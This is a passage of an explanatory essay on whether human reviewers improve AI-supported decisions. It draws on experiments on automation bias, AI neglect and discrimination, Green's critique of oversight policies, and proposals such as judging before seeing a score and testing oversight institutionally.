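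About a third of the people who could change a concept never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on the sparrows to 86 per cent, significantly better than with the model's answer alone. Bogani and colleagues conclude that correction helps if the task is hard, the concepts are easy to check and people use the feature. They acknowledge that those who used it may have been more careful, but think this can't be the whole explanation, because excluding the inactive people made no difference for the emails. However, being careful may help more with feathers, which anyone can check, than with a debatable concept like "time pressure" in an email. The randomised comparison, 83 per cent against 82, is the safer estimate of what the ability to correct adds.

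People chose fairly well which concepts to correct. They changed 33 per cent of the bird concepts that the model had got wrong and 5 per cent of those it had got right. For the emails, the figures were 22 and 9 per cent.

### Right and wrong overrides

Whether a reviewer improves on a model depends on two rates: how often the reviewer rejects wrong answers, and how often right ones. In the sparrow experiment, people who could change concepts were right about 89 per cent of the pictures that the model classified correctly and 60 per cent of those it got wrong. For 1,000 pictures, that would give:

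| | Model right (800) | Model wrong (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Person agrees | 712 | 80 |
| Person overrides | 88 | 120 |

The overrides correct 120 wrong answers and change 88 right ones to wrong, so accuracy rises from 80 to 83.2 per cent. Accepting the remaining 80 wrong answers is over-reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount evidence against it. Rejecting the 88 right answers is under-reliance, and researchers call a general reluctance to use advice from algorithms algorithm aversion.

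The number of overrides alone shows little about whether decisions improved. Someone who overrode 208 of these answers at random would correct about 42 wrong answers and replace about 166 right ones with wrong ones, and accuracy would fall to about 68 per cent. Real reviewers can also choose badly which answers to override. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

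The table also suggests why corrections might help a poor model and harm a good one. Suppose people are still right 89 per cent of the time when the model is right and 60 per cent of the time when it is wrong. If the model is right with probability p, their accuracy is 0.89p + 0.60(1 − p), which is higher than p only if p is below about 0.85. With a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, their corrections would lower accuracy to 88 per cent. People might override a better model less often, but the blackjack players with the 98.9 per cent model still made many moves that were worse than the ones it suggested.

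Automation bias can appear even when the error is easy to see. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's answers, with each of the five parts already marked correct or incorrect. The suggested grade was always 5 out of 10, but the fair grade was 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient one. Some teachers read that a colleague had suggested the grade, others that an algorithm had.

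In the harsh version, teachers' final grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had suggested the 5, and 1.59 points away if they thought an algorithm had. In a regression, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22 per cent of the 1.39 points. In the lenient version, the supposed source of the suggestion made no significant difference. If insurance reviewers behave like these teachers, they will be most reluctant to correct a machine when it has been too harsh on somebody, which is when people ask for a review.

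Specialists can also rely on a system too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, an error called "AI neglect" in an MIT IDE interview with one of the researchers. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own judgements. Suppose a radiologist and a network both start from even odds of disease and, based on the same faint shadow, both arrive at 3 to 1. If the shadow is the only evidence, the odds remain 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. A radiologist who treats the network's prediction as separate evidence multiplies the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent.

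Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. This counts against the insurer's process, in which a physician reads the network's score before deciding.

### Do reviewers add their own bias?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). It recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if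 they chose well.

One group decided without advice. A second had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the second and third groups which system they had, and warned the third that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice, but they earned no more with a system than without one.

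The advice still changed who got chosen. Without it, the professionals tended to favour women over men. This tendency disappeared with the fair system and turned into a bias against women with the generic one. Germans preferred German applicants and Italians preferred Italians, and these preferences affected choices equally with either system or none. So the professionals passed on part of the machine's bias and added their own. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

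The evidence on judges is similarly mixed. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, judges in one experiment followed a risk assessment's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing found that race, age, employment and marital status all predicted when judges departed from the advice. But another study found that some judges did better than the algorithm, so some overrides rest on something useful.

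Nobody can fill in the two-by-two table for decisions that have no single correct answer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* studies one such case, university admissions, where reviewers weigh several goals. It therefore examines only whether the same applicant would get a different decision if the algorithm had produced a different score. This can show that reviewers pass on arbitrary variation in the scores, but not whether they are right to depart from them.

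### Green's criticism

Ben Green, who studies public-sector algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make it acceptable to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. Agencies and vendors can point to the human safeguard, and they can avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

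The neural network that recognised only the hospital scanner's marker shows how this could happen. Hardly anybody would let it diagnose patients alone, but a hospital might approve it if a physician checked each result. If the physician then accepted an incorrect output of 0.74, the mistake would look like the physician's.

The evidence since 2021 supports a somewhat weaker version of Green's first step. People in the sparrow experiment did improve on the model, and some judges improve on theirs. But the experiments don't support the assumption that a person will catch errors merely because the rules require someone to be involved. That is enough for Green's second step, since the policies offer human oversight as a safeguard before anyone has checked that it works. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, adds that overseers sometimes introduce errors into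 results that were accurate or fair, so the safeguard may also do harm.

### Would better conditions help?

One reply is that reviewers fail because they work under bad conditions. Green himself told the Financial Times that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (reported in Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that reviewers judge a case before they see the recommendation, see a range instead of a single figure, and give a written reason whether they agree or disagree. It also proposes that managers keep the workload low enough for people to think, and audit some of the agreements for rubber-stamping.

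Experiments support a few such measures. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists performed better when given contextual information, but not when given the AI's predictions. This is a reason for the insurer to give the physician the medical records and the applicant's letter.

Judging first also has some support. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that designs of this kind, which make people think before they accept an answer, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. People liked those designs least, so an insurer's staff might work around them.

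Reviewers probably correct more errors when corrections are easy to make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels. They were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. A rule that requires a written reason only when the reviewer disagrees could therefore discourage the overrides it is meant to document.

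Warning people about AI errors reduces the influence of a biased system's advice but doesn't eliminate it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), students diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark or more light cells. A biased system advised them on 60 samples, and they then classified 25 more alone. Students who read that the system was wrong 20 per cent of the time followed fewer of its mistakes than students who read that it was right 80 per cent of the time. They also carried less of its bias into the samples they classified alone. A general warning about possible errors also helped. In the last experiment, however, people who received advice and a warning still made more errors than people who received no advice. The task was easy without help, so advice could do little to improve their accuracy.

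Studies of explanations have had mixed results. Vicente and Matute cite some in which explanations reduced over-reliance, others in which they increased it, and a meta-analysis that found no significant effect on how well people and AI perform together. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists among common assumptions that explanations improve oversight, that operators have the authority to decide, and that they have suitable means of overriding the system.

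Unlike a warning or an explanation, authority is necessary for a reviewer to change a decision. A physician who can't grant cover can't reverse a refusal, so the insurer needs to give the physician that power whatever the experiments find. But nobody has shown that having more power makes reviewers better at choosing which cases to reverse. Lighter workloads, audits and requiring reviewers to give written reasons when they agree could plausibly help too, but the experiments with teachers, recruiters, radiologists and students did not test these measures.

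The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also asked for guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Guidance is easy to try, but feedback is harder to provide because an insurer that wrongly refuses healthy people may never learn that they stayed healthy. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues describe the overseer's task as detecting malfunctions and violations of rights and then intervening. Override buttons and legal authority help with intervening, but most of the failures in the experiments were in detection.

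### Reviewing the system before it reviews people

Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that any human oversight it plans would work. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, also calls for mandatory tests of human oversight. It begins with the self-driving car that hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. The car had driven itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. The operator was supposed to oversee the car, but a test with real operators would probably have shown that they stop paying attention.

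The insurer could run such a test with old scans for which specialists later confirmed the diagnosis. It would mix these scans, including some that the network got wrong, into the physicians' ordinary work and count how many of the network's right and wrong answers the physicians overrode. If they overrode more right answers than wrong ones, the insurer would have to change the procedure or drop the network.

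Institutional review doesn't replace review of individual cases, because a network can pass every test of average performance and still be wrong about one applicant. Green acknowledges that human discretion is valuable in circumstances that rule-makers didn't foresee, but he objects to treating it as proof that the algorithm is safe.

### The value of being heard

Another reply is that people should have a hearing even if hearings don't make decisions more accurate. The refused applicant may want an answer from someone who has read the letter and can be held responsible for the decision.

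Old evidence suggests that people value having a say. For *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had an experimenter set a work target for students. Some students could comment before the target was set, some only afterwards, when their comments could no longer change it, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, and those who commented too late still thought it fairer than those who had no say did.

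This supports human review and also strengthens Green's objection. If a hearing makes a procedure seem fairer even when the hearing can't affect the result, an insurer could satisfy many applicants by listening to them politely, without correcting any wrong refusals.
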